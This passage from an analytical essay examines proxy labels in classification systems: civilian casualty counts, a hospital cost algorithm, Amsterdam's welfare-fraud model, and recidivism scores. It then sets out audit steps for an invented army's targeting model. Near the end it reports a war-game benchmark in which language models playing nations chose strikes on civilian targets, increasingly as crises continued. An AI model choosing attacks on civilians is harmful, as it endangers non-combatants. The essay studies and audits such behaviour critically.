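provided the classifications of the known people are correct. The distance between the two limits is u / n, the most that any default rule can change the result. In the opening example it is 70 percentage points. A report of "90 fighters and 10 civilians" would look the same from an army that had identified all 100 people as from one that had identified only 30.

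Listing people of unknown status separately can help narrow down a dispute over civilian deaths, as counts from the 2014 war in Gaza show. Wikipedia's *2014 Israel–Gaza conflict* reproduces a count by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, which listed 2,189 dead: 1,486 believed to be civilians, 557 militants and 146 of unknown status. The civilian share was therefore between 68% and 75%, depending on how many of the unknown people were civilians. The Israeli military counted 2,127 dead and put the civilian share at 55%. OCHA's unknown cases can't account for this difference, because its civilian share would be 68% even if all of them were militants.

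The unknown people cannot account for that difference. Even if all 146 had been militants, OCHA would have counted 703 militants, compared with about 957 in the Israeli count. The military must have classified about 250 more people as militants, and OCHA presumably believed most of them were civilians. The two sides therefore disagreed about the evidence on those people or about the definition of a militant, and a better default rule for unknown people would not have settled that disagreement.

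An Israeli research centre that checked victims by name also used an unknown category. At one stage, ITIC (2014) had classified 208 people as terrorist operatives, 240 as uninvolved civilians, and 44 as unknown, which puts the civilian share between 49% and 58%, depending on how many of the unknown people were civilians. Those 492 people may not have been typical of everyone killed, but listing the unknown people separately lets readers see how many cases were still undecided.

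A later UN inquiry reported 2,251 Palestinian dead, "including 1,462 civilians", as summarised in OCHA's *Key figures on the 2014 hostilities*. The other 789 were not necessarily all fighters, because the figures do not show how many of them had no established status.

An army could abuse an "unknown" category by putting every awkward death in it and declining to investigate. Publishing both the lowest and highest possible civilian shares removes much of the benefit, because each unexamined death raises the highest. The army with 70 unidentified dead could honestly report only that its model's precision was between 20% and 90%, which is too wide a range to justify relying on the model for another strike.

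## Proxy categories in health care, welfare and policing

After a strike, an army may never find out who the dead were. Hospitals, welfare offices and courts also sort people by proxies, but those people go on seeing doctors, filing forms and answering questions, so researchers can sometimes compare the proxy with what it is meant to measure.

### Cost in place of medical need

Many American hospitals offer patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who should get it. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studies one of the largest of these tools, drawing on rare access to its inputs, its scores and the patients'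 later records.

The construct was the need for care. The manufacturer chose a patient's total medical costs in the following year as the label. This was a reasonable choice because sicker people usually cost more to treat, insurers record every bill, and one purpose of the extra help was to save money. Other companies, non-profit hospitals and government agencies had made the same choice.

The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of scores. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses misses illnesses that no doctor has found, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) warns that poor access to care leaves such gaps in medical data. But blood tests and blood pressure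 readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

The model predicted costs accurately. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less than White patients, probably because they had more trouble getting care and less trust in doctors. The model did not use race as an input, but even perfect cost predictions would therefore have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

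Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on selection in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not have done this at the time, because the simulation uses illnesses recorded during the year that the model was predicting. In a more realistic test, they trained new models on different labels and changed nothing else.

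| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for about a quarter less of the spending and 40% more of the illness than the group selected using total costs.

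Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors saw the scores along with other information and decided whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. Under the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The published result comes from a trial on the company's data, and both sides hoped to build the new label into a later version of the product.

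### Applications "worth investigating"

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems from the start. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. The city's fraud investigators and data scientists had begun designing their own model, Smart Check, in 2019 to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding more of the applications with serious errors. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw examined the model with the city's help, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) carries their account.

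The city investigates applications that may be unlawful, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's official entry on Smart Check. But the model's label was "investigation-worthy", which the team took from 3,400 past investigations. City staff had decided which cases deserved the label, and the city admitted that their decisions were open to subjective interpretation. An investigation could end in a rejection, a smaller payment or a corrected form, so an "investigation-worthy" application was not necessarily fraudulent.

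The model scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some features, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

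The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. It chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged:

share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
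| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but the other rows all show the model treating non-Dutch applicants more harshly. People with a non-Western nationality fared worst on the city's chosen measure. They were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality.

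The team corrected this by reweighting the training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the opposite among the remaining cases. The gap almost disappeared. However, the two groups now differed more in how often flags were wrong, and full-time parents became worse off relative to other applicants. Lighthouse Reports notes that some such trade-off is unavoidable when the label is more common in one group than another.

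In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on about 1,600 real applications. Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025) report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that investigations increased and that the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The councillor in charge ended the pilot that November.

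Investigations probably increased because the model's cut-off for flagging applicants was too low. The table's figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in that data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% was the true base rate and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 27% of Dutch applicants, and only about one flag in nine would be right. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the problem was the cut-off, which the city could easily have fixed. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though with 1,600 applications some of it may be chance.

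The process was still unfair after Amsterdam abandoned the model. The city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often than others. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human decision-makers. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but repeatedly postponed it.

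### Arrest in place of offending

Amsterdam could investigate an application to check whether it was correct, but courts have no similar way to discover every crime that someone commits. Judges and parole boards across the United States use risk scores to help decide whom to release. They want to know whether a person will offend again, but developers train the models on later arrests or convictions because those are what the authorities record.

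The best-known tool is COMPAS, from a company then called Northpointe. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had classified Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe answered that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Mathematicians then proved that a model can meet both standards only in special cases, such as when it makes no errors. But both sides measured reoffending by the authorities' records. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out that neither standard prevents a model from preserving a bias in the outcome itself.

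Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom will offend again. Police patrol one neighbourhood heavily, so they arrest more of its offenders and more people who have done nothing. In both neighbourhoods, a model flags 80% of the people who will be arrested and 10% of everyone else.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders arrested | 100 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
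| Non-offenders arrested | 50 of 800 | 10 of 800 |
| Flagged, among people arrested | 80% | 80% |
| Flagged, among people not arrested | 10% | 10% |
| **Flagged, among offenders** | **45%** | **28%** |
| **Flagged, among non-offenders** | **14%** | **11%** |

An auditor with only arrest data would find perfectly balanced error rates. Yet innocent people are more likely to be flagged in the heavily policed neighbourhood, and offenders are more likely to escape notice in the other one. (The last two rows assume that, among people with the same arrest outcome, the model flags offenders and non-offenders equally often.)

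Adding information can make this worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compare two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, he is also less likely to offend in future. But he is more likely to be arrested, so a model that includes neighbourhood gives him the higher score. In general, developers should leave out a feature if, given the other features, it is positively related to the proxy but negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 felony cases, but they had to simulate the offending. Whether leaving out neighbourhood helped depended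 on what they assumed about crime in the neighbourhood.

*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) measures speeding directly, using location data from 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a ticket than White drivers travelling at the same speed. A model trained on those tickets would overstate how much minority drivers speed.

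This study is the strongest recent evidence that enforcement records can misrepresent behaviour, because the researchers measured the behaviour itself. It does not show how large the bias in arrest data is. Police have more discretion over a speeding car than over a reported murder, and the results may not apply beyond Lyft drivers or Florida, according to a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute.

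Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reanalyze the COMPAS data using methods meant to separate the effect of race from other factors. They find racial bias in the data and report that common models make it worse. They also dispute the view that making such a model fairer endangers the public by leading courts to release more people who go on to commit crimes. Researchers estimate that risk from rearrests, so biased rearrest records make the estimate unreliable. This is a good reason to doubt the risk, but it does not prove that there is none. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves say that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist.

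### A better label or no prediction

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded from the hospital study that biased labels are fixable, provided developers understand the field well enough to build better ones. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, are much less hopeful. They criticize the use of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and to make decisions about them on that basis. They collected 47 real applications from 387 articles, reports and other documents, then tested eight of the most consequential against seven objections from earlier research. They argue that the same flaws recur, that technical changes rarely fix them, and that they cancel out the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. They would therefore treat such a system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws, which might be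 possible for some systems.

One objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The hospital programme has this problem even with a better label. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most from extra help, but some may be too ill for more appointments to make a difference. To find out who benefits, hospitals need evidence about the effect of the help, which a prediction of illness does not provide.

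In defence of prediction, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* that predictive algorithms can make decisions more efficient and more equitable under the right circumstances. Chen's question about human decision-makers supports this view, because rejecting a model leaves the decision to human judgment. Developers can also improve a model without choosing a new label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict medical costs, using a synthetic version of the hospital data. The model that left out past costs and demographic details identified more patients with at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tested.

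Coston and Kawakami (2022) take a middle position in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. They want developers to examine whether a prediction would be valid before deciding whether to build the tool. In an interview for Cursor, *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts finds it difficult to say whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect welfare fraud, but suggests that preventing the fraud might be better.

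The choice of remedy should depend on whether a closer measure of the construct exists and on what a false positive does to a person. The case for a better label is strong in health care, because hospitals had better measures of illness in their own records and a patient flagged by mistake only gets a nurse he does not need. Courts have no good record of offending, and a false positive can keep someone in prison, so Wang and colleagues' burden of proof is reasonable. Speeding requires no prediction because a camera can measure it. Smart Check falls between these cases. An investigator can usually establish whether an application is correct, but only through the intrusive check that the model was meant to ration.

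Institutions that continue to use prediction can still choose who bears the consequences of uncertainty. Several models may be equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular prisoner. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of the RisCanvi system in Catalonia's prisons, recommends using the lowest of the competing risk estimates. Of the policies tested, this default had the best balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to people who reoffend and people who don't. There is also a moral argument for it, because in a punitive system the individual is harmed when the institution overestimates risk.

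### How far the comparison with war holds

The hospital software confirms that the problem with a label such as "operative" can also occur in civilian systems. Smart Check's training data came from people whom officials had already investigated, much as SKYNET's couriers came from existing intelligence files. Whether someone fights for an armed group, like whether an application is correct, is a fact about the present, so arguments that the future is unpredictable have less force against targeting systems than arguments about labels do.

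The law's lesson about defaults also applies in these fields. The Catalan recommendation resolves doubt in the individual's favour, as the presumption of civilian status does. The gang-membership form resolves it against the individual, since even the lowest score cannot clear anyone.

Military and civilian systems differ only in degree in how secret they are. Amsterdam, unusually, disclosed its model and ran the journalists' tests on data it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere, and companies normally keep their medical algorithms secret. Armies have a reason for secrecy that civilian bodies lack, because they need to keep their proxies from an enemy.

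Like fighters, some civilians hide from the systems that classify them. Fraudsters conceal income and burglars avoid witnesses, though patients rarely have a reason to hide an illness. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) treats it as a red flag when earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people strategically changed their behaviour. Armed groups do this to survive, and war changes everyone else's habits too. In Amsterdam, a city at peace, Smart Check's bias reversed between data from 2021–22 and a pilot in 2023. A model of wartime behaviour could go wrong much faster. But an army can watch one suspect for days and combine many kinds of intelligence, which a welfare office cannot lawfully do. Amsterdam's failure is therefore a reason to demand testing of military systems, but it does not prove that they must fail.

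The greatest difference from lethal targeting is that people can survive a mistake and contest it, and their cases show officials where the category fails. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a single mother, because a neighbour who worked there had recorded a male friend's visits. She went to court and won. Courts cannot undo all the harm of a wrongful accusation, and some of the families in the childcare scandal fell into poverty. But a man killed by mistake cannot give evidence about who he was, so the army loses information it would need to correct its label.

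## How auditors can test a category

If the people harmed by a mistake cannot report it, someone else has to look for it. In an audit, people who did not build a system examine how it works and whom it misclassifies. The seven steps below would suit a hospital or a welfare office as well as an army. The running example is the invented territory, where the army has flagged 59,000 people as "operatives" and reports a precision of 68%. In this example, the army gives the auditors everything they ask for.

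| Step | What the auditors need | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the construct | The law or policy behind the system, and an official who can say what the system is for | Whether the institution has a definition |
| 2. Trace definitions, labels and default rules | Old code, instructions to labelling staff, minutes, interviews | Who changed the category, and when |
| 3. Check a random sample | The full list of flagged people, their files, independent experts | Precision under each rival definition |
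| 4. Change the label | The training data and code, and the role of each person in the data | Who is on the list because of the label |
| 5. Vary the cut-off and the treatment of unknowns | Everyone's score, and a record of which files were unclear | How much the results depend on these choices |
| 6. Break down the errors | Role, sex, age and district, with population counts | Which groups the errors fall on |
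| 7. Look for unwanted stand-ins | The model's inner workings, and data on the trait in question | Whether the model relies on a substitute for that trait |

### The definition and its history

For the first step, auditors can use Wallach and colleagues' division of measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "member". The systematized concept is one explicit definition that specifies the observable things the concept causes or consists of. The third level is the measurement instruments, such as classifiers and instructions for annotators, and the fourth is the measurements themselves.

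The auditors' first task is to write the systematized concept, which requires no knowledge of code. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring how much of a language model's output demeans social groups. The auditors would choose the groups, then list patterns to count, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease. A disabled reader could object at this stage that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

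In the invented territory, the auditors might write the definition as "a person with a lasting role in the armed group that involves fighting", cite the ICRC's guidance, and list the conduct that would show such a role. They should also write down the main competing definitions, including the broader American test. If the army's lawyers and data scientists give them different definitions, that disagreement is the auditors' first finding, even before they review any files.

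The second step is to build a timeline of every change to a definition, a label source or a default rule, recording when it was made and who approved it. For this army, the timeline might show that a data scientist who was short of examples added the police and civil defence payrolls to the training data in March. The longer list and the higher reported precision followed in April. No lawyer had approved the change, and the commanders who welcomed the better figure did not know about it.

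Auditors also have to read some of the original records, because a database field may not contain what its name suggests. *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S, et al., 2023) uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, whose database was supposed to list the rights each applicant said a government had violated. In about a quarter of the 50 cases the researchers sampled, the list was incomplete, apparently because the court's staff had left out the lesser allegations. The researchers learned of the problem only when the lawyers reading the cases pointed it out.

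### Checking 400 people

In the third step, the auditors draw 400 names at random from the 59,000 and give the files to experts who do not work for the army. The experts should not see anyone's score or one another's answers. It also helps to mix in some files of people the model did not flag, so that the experts cannot assume every file belongs to a suspect.

Suppose the experts judge that 108 of the 400 are fighters under the ICRC's guidance, which is 27%. Another sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the auditors calculate a margin of error. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is

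1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.27 and n = 400, this comes to 0.044, or about 4 points. The share of fighters on the whole list is therefore probably between 23% and 31%.

The experts classify the same 400 people under the other definitions too. They find 25 ammunition drivers and occasional fighters whom only the American approach would add, and 163 police officers and civil defence workers. (Assume that the police only keep order.)

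| Definition | People in the sample who fit | Share | Margin | Estimate for the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC guidance | 108 | 27% | 4 points | 16,000 |
| American approach | 133 | 33% | 5 points | 20,000 |
| The army's "operative" | 271 | 68% | 5 points | 40,000 |

The army's figure of 68% is accurate for its own label, but it falls far outside the margin of error for either legal definition, so chance in the sampling cannot explain the difference.

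A sample of 400 is enough because the margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the length of the list. Halving the margin takes four times as many files. The margin covers only random sampling error. If the experts rely on the same faulty phone records as the model, they will repeat its mistakes throughout the sample, and the margin will not reflect them.

Auditors also cannot use this sample to tell how many fighters the model missed. The 941,000 people it did not flag include about 4,000 fighters, so 400 random files from that group would contain about two. To measure misses, auditors need a much larger sample or a separate list of known fighters that the developers never used.

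### Why experts disagree

Experts will disagree on some files, and the reasons matter more than the number of disagreements. One expert may have overlooked a page, a problem that training and better checking reduce. The file may lack a fact that both would consider decisive, which investigation can uncover. Or both may know everything relevant but hold different views of who counts as a fighter, and none of these remedies will settle that disagreement.

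Much apparent disagreement between annotators disappears when they review their answers. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic reasoning in comments, annotators reviewed the answers on which they differed. Before the review, they gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that could both be right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different interpretations, and the annotators usually accepted the other reading as valid.

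Missing information was the main problem for Xu and colleagues. Two specialists in human rights law read 40 cases and highlighted the words that supported their predictions of the outcome. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa averaged only 0.24. It was 0.09 where the database had omitted the allegation in question and 0.28 elsewhere. Agreement was also low in cases about the right to a fair trial. That right has many parts, and nobody had told the lawyers which part was at issue.

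The low average does not mean that human rights lawyers rarely agree about cases, because two lawyers are a small sample and agreement on exact words is a demanding test. But auditors can learn from the pattern, because the missing information concerned the question, and a longer case file would not have supplied it. An expert asked whether soldiers may attack a man needs to know whether the question is about attacking him today, at home, or while he is laying a mine.

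Xu and colleagues also looked for real legal disputes. They expected the lawyers to agree less on cases that had divided the court's judges, but the lawyers agreed more (0.34 against 0.22). The researchers suggest that the law had settled by the time the lawyers read the cases. Alternatively, a split vote may be a poor proxy for a dispute about which facts matter.

The form that experts fill in can also create or hide disagreement. If it allows only one answer, two experts who both think a case could go either way may tick different boxes and appear to disagree, or tick the same box and appear certain. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves that nobody can recover the experts' real views from such answers, even if the experts make no mistakes. The paper recommends letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable,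 or adding an option for cases that could go either way. In its simulations, decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the whole population of raters 30% of the time, and moving from one rating to three helped more than any other change tested.

Auditors could adapt a procedure used in medicine for sorting disagreements. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which tests AI on the records of patients with a blood cancer, an adjudicator saw two doctors' answers side by side, with the evidence each had selected, and recorded the type of disagreement. One type covered errors too small to change a clinical decision, and another covered answers that were both correct but differed in detail. An auditor could use both types. The second would cover "fighter" and "member of a mortar crew", which are compatible answers. An auditor would need to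 split a third type, "ambiguous question or evidence", because it combines records that lack information with questions that have several defensible readings, and the two need different remedies.

Suppose that in the invented territory the two experts disagree about 70 of the 400 files. The auditors show each expert the other's reasons, and 20 of the disagreements turn out to be slips. The auditors then ask each expert what fact would change their mind and send investigators to look for it, which resolves another 25. For the last 25 files, the auditors ask each expert to apply the other's definition. If each then reaches the other's original answer, they agree on the facts about the man and disagree about the law. These 25 files are about the drivers and occasional fighters who account for the difference between the first two rows of the table.

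The auditors could eliminate these disagreements by training every expert to use the ICRC's guidance. This would produce a high kappa, but the training manual would then contain the choice between the competing views, and fewer people would see it there than in the results. High agreement is good evidence of validity only if nobody has told the experts which side to take.

### Changing the label, the cut-off and the unknowns

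The sample shows who is on the list, but not how they got there. In the fourth step, the auditors retrain the model with a different label and change nothing else, as researchers did when they replaced cost with illness in the hospital software. Here they would relabel the police and civil defence workers in the training data as non-members. This would remove 23,400 people from the list, all of them police officers or civil defence workers.

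Real results would be less tidy, because some methods, including random forests, give a slightly different list each time they are trained. The auditors should therefore first retrain several times with the original label to see how many names change by chance. They may also find that two labels produce nearly the same list, in which case the choice of definition makes little difference to who is flagged, however important it is to lawyers.

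The fifth step tests the choices that developers tend to make last and explain least, such as the cut-off. Auditors can vary the cut-off by sorting the 400 files by score and recalculating precision at different points. Perhaps only 40 of the files will lie just above the current cut-off, so the estimate of precision in that range would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. It is better to draw extra files from that range and give each file there less weight in the overall total.

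Auditors should treat unclear files the same way. Suppose the experts agreed that 60 of the 400 files contained too little information to judge, and the auditors had counted those people as civilians. Leaving them out raises the share of fighters from 27% to 32%, and counting them as fighters raises it to 42%. The auditors should publish all three figures.

A default of this kind can reverse a comparison between models. Guerdan and colleagues tested five language models as judges of toxic comments, using a dataset in which "not toxic" and "hard to say" shared a category. The researchers had to assume what share of the people who picked that category would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. When they assumed none, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the human raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on only 6%. When they assumed 40%, Mistral Small matched the raters on every comment,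 although its answers had not changed. It probably called nearly everything toxic, which became the right answer once the researchers counted enough doubtful ratings as toxic.

### Who bears the errors

In the sixth step, the auditors break down the errors by role, sex, age and place, because error rates can differ widely between groups. The sample contains 163 police officers and civil defence workers, which implies about 24,000 on the whole list. The territory has 30,000 of them, so the model has flagged about 80%, compared with 2% of other civilians. The average for all civilians, 4.4%, does not describe the risk to either group.

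This calculation requires population counts as well as the sample. Without the counts, the auditors would know what share of the flagged police are civilians (all of them, in this example) but not how likely a policeman is to be flagged. The auditors also have to use the experts' classifications instead of the army's records of past strikes, which may have counted dead policemen as operatives.

Error rates for small groups are uncertain. If the sample includes ten women and the experts judge nine to be civilians, the true error rate for flagged women could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. A low number of errors can also mislead. An army that removes every woman from its list will wrongly flag no women, but this reflects an assumption about who fights, not the model's accuracy. A cluster of errors in one district is worth investigating because a single unreliable informer may have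 caused it.

Error rates may differ between groups because the model uses a person's role directly, because it uses something that merely accompanies that role, or because the groups differ in a way that is relevant to fighting. Auditors need to examine the model's internal workings to tell these causes apart.

### Finding a stand-in inside a model

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for the seventh step. The paper defines a proxy as a feature that stands in for a protected trait such as race or gender, a narrower meaning than "a stand-in for the construct". The method looks for parts of a model that are strongly associated with the trait and also influence the decision.

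They show why both conditions matter with the example of a bank that knows applicants' postcodes, some mostly White and others mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the White postcodes, it is using postcode as a proxy for race. If it lends in a mixture of postcodes unrelated to race, it is not, even though it could have worked out applicants' race from the same data. A bank trying to hide its use of race might lend in the White postcodes and also make offers to other people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably refuse. Its offers could then look balanced to an auditor who saw nothing else, but an auditor who could read the program would find the step that separates White postcodes from Black ones.

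To measure association between a part's result X and a trait Z, Datta and colleagues use

1 − (H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)) / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each perfectly predicts the other. Prediction has to work in both directions, because with enough data some combination of inputs will predict almost any trait.

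To measure a part's influence, auditors take its result for one random person, replace it with the result for another, and leave everything else unchanged. The influence is the share of these swaps that change the final decision. A program checks every part of the model and reports those that exceed a chosen minimum on both measures.

In the invented territory, the auditors might suspect a part of the model that detects a burst of calls after an explosion, followed by a drive towards it. Suppose they test it on 1,000 people, 100 of them rescue workers, and the pattern appears in 90 of the rescue workers and 9 of the other 900 people. The association is 0.59. If the model flagged people on this pattern alone, a swap would change the decision about 18% of the time. Neither number looks high, although the pattern picks out rescue workers very well. The minimum values for these two measures are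 therefore also cut-offs that someone has to justify.

A match may be justified, and Datta and colleagues leave that decision to a "normative judgment oracle", meaning people with the relevant legal or ethical expertise. In a set of Japanese credit decisions, they found that a question about joblessness had some association with gender, but a lender might have a good business reason to ask it. In American census-type data on about 48,000 people, they removed gender and trained a model to predict income as if for a loan. The model's first question was about relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife", and its use would be much harder to defend. Their repair program replaced a different question further down with a fixed answer, which greatly reduced the influence of relationship status on the outcome.

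*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), by the same team, applies the definition to private information, so the method is not limited to traits that discrimination law protects. Army auditors could test whether a category is a proxy for religion or for work as a journalist.

To use the program, auditors need access to the model's code. They also need data on the trait, which the institution may never have collected. The model's owner must cooperate, because someone who wanted to hide a stand-in could spread it across many small parts that each have little influence. The program works for decision trees, random forests and simple statistical models. Datta and colleagues could not use it on deep neural networks, which include today's language models, because these have far too many parts to go through one by one.

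### Language models as classifiers and advisers

A language model can classify people without training on labelled militants. An analyst gives it a man's file and asks whether he is a member of the armed group. Auditors can read the definition of "member" if the prompt includes one. Otherwise, the model has to rely on what it learned about the word from its training text. Wallach and colleagues describe the same problem in human annotators. Two well-known tests for stereotypes in language models used crowdworkers who had only a general definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted as one.

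One part of the audit becomes easier because the auditors don't need to retrain anything. They can run the 400 files through the model with each rival definition in the prompt, and then with only the word "member" and no definition. They should repeat each run, since answers can vary. If the answers for "member" most closely match those for the army's definition of "operative", the analysts have been using that definition without choosing it.

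Auditors should be careful about using another language model as a judge in place of experts. Developers usually validate such a judge by checking how often it agrees with the majority of human raters. In the toxicity study, Guerdan and colleagues found that this could lead developers to pick a judge that performed 34% worse than one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

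A model that advises on targets needs a different test from one that classifies people. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models in 90 simulated crises. Each crisis began with one nation's surprise attack on another, and a single model then played all six invented nations for 14 turns. Each nation could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which ranged from peace talks to air strikes. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, split equally among military targets, civilian targets and "dual-use" targets such as ports and power stations.

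| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Turns with a civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Turns with a civilian strike, turns 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

All three models became more dangerous as the crisis went on, which a test with a single question would not have revealed. LLaMA 3.1 was clearly more likely than the others to strike a civilian target at some point. The differences between the models in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. Civilian strikes varied little between crises set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, though with ten simulations per model and region, Drinkall could have missed a modest effect.

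Six nations with three actions each over 14 turns can take 252 actions, so even LLaMA 3.1 chose a civilian strike only about once in 70 opportunities. Drinkall accepts that making half of the available actions strikes may have encouraged aggression, and there were no human players for comparison. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these rates are better evidence that models can differ than of how a model used by an army today would behave.

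The benchmark also uses proxies for legality, and the audit steps apply to them. Drinkall fixed each target's category in advance. That is reasonable for a place of worship "during services", but in law a railway station is either a military objective or a civilian object, depending on its use and the advantage of destroying it. Drinkall points this out and uses "dual-use" only as a description. The count of dual-use strikes therefore cannot show how many were unlawful. The printed prompts never mention the law of war, so the simulations test what the models do without legal instructions, not whether they can follow such instructions.

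Military targets have no casualty figure, so a strike on a weapons factory adds nothing to a model's civilian harm score, even though the workers inside are civilians. For the other targets, Drinkall averaged the death tolls of the three deadliest events that a keyword search found for each type. A hospital counts as 210 deaths because one of its three events killed 471 people, while the other two killed an average of 80. Drinkall calls the values rough and suitable only for comparing models.

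An auditor who traces the definitions will also find a smaller problem. The main text lists a commercial airport among the civilian targets and gives a refugee camp a value of 86, while the appendices list a school instead of the airport and give the camp a value of 64. These discrepancies are probably clerical errors. They do not affect how often the models struck civilian targets, but they could change the harm scores. Anyone can find them because Drinkall published the prompts, the target list and the sources of the casualty figures.

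### What the auditors cannot decide

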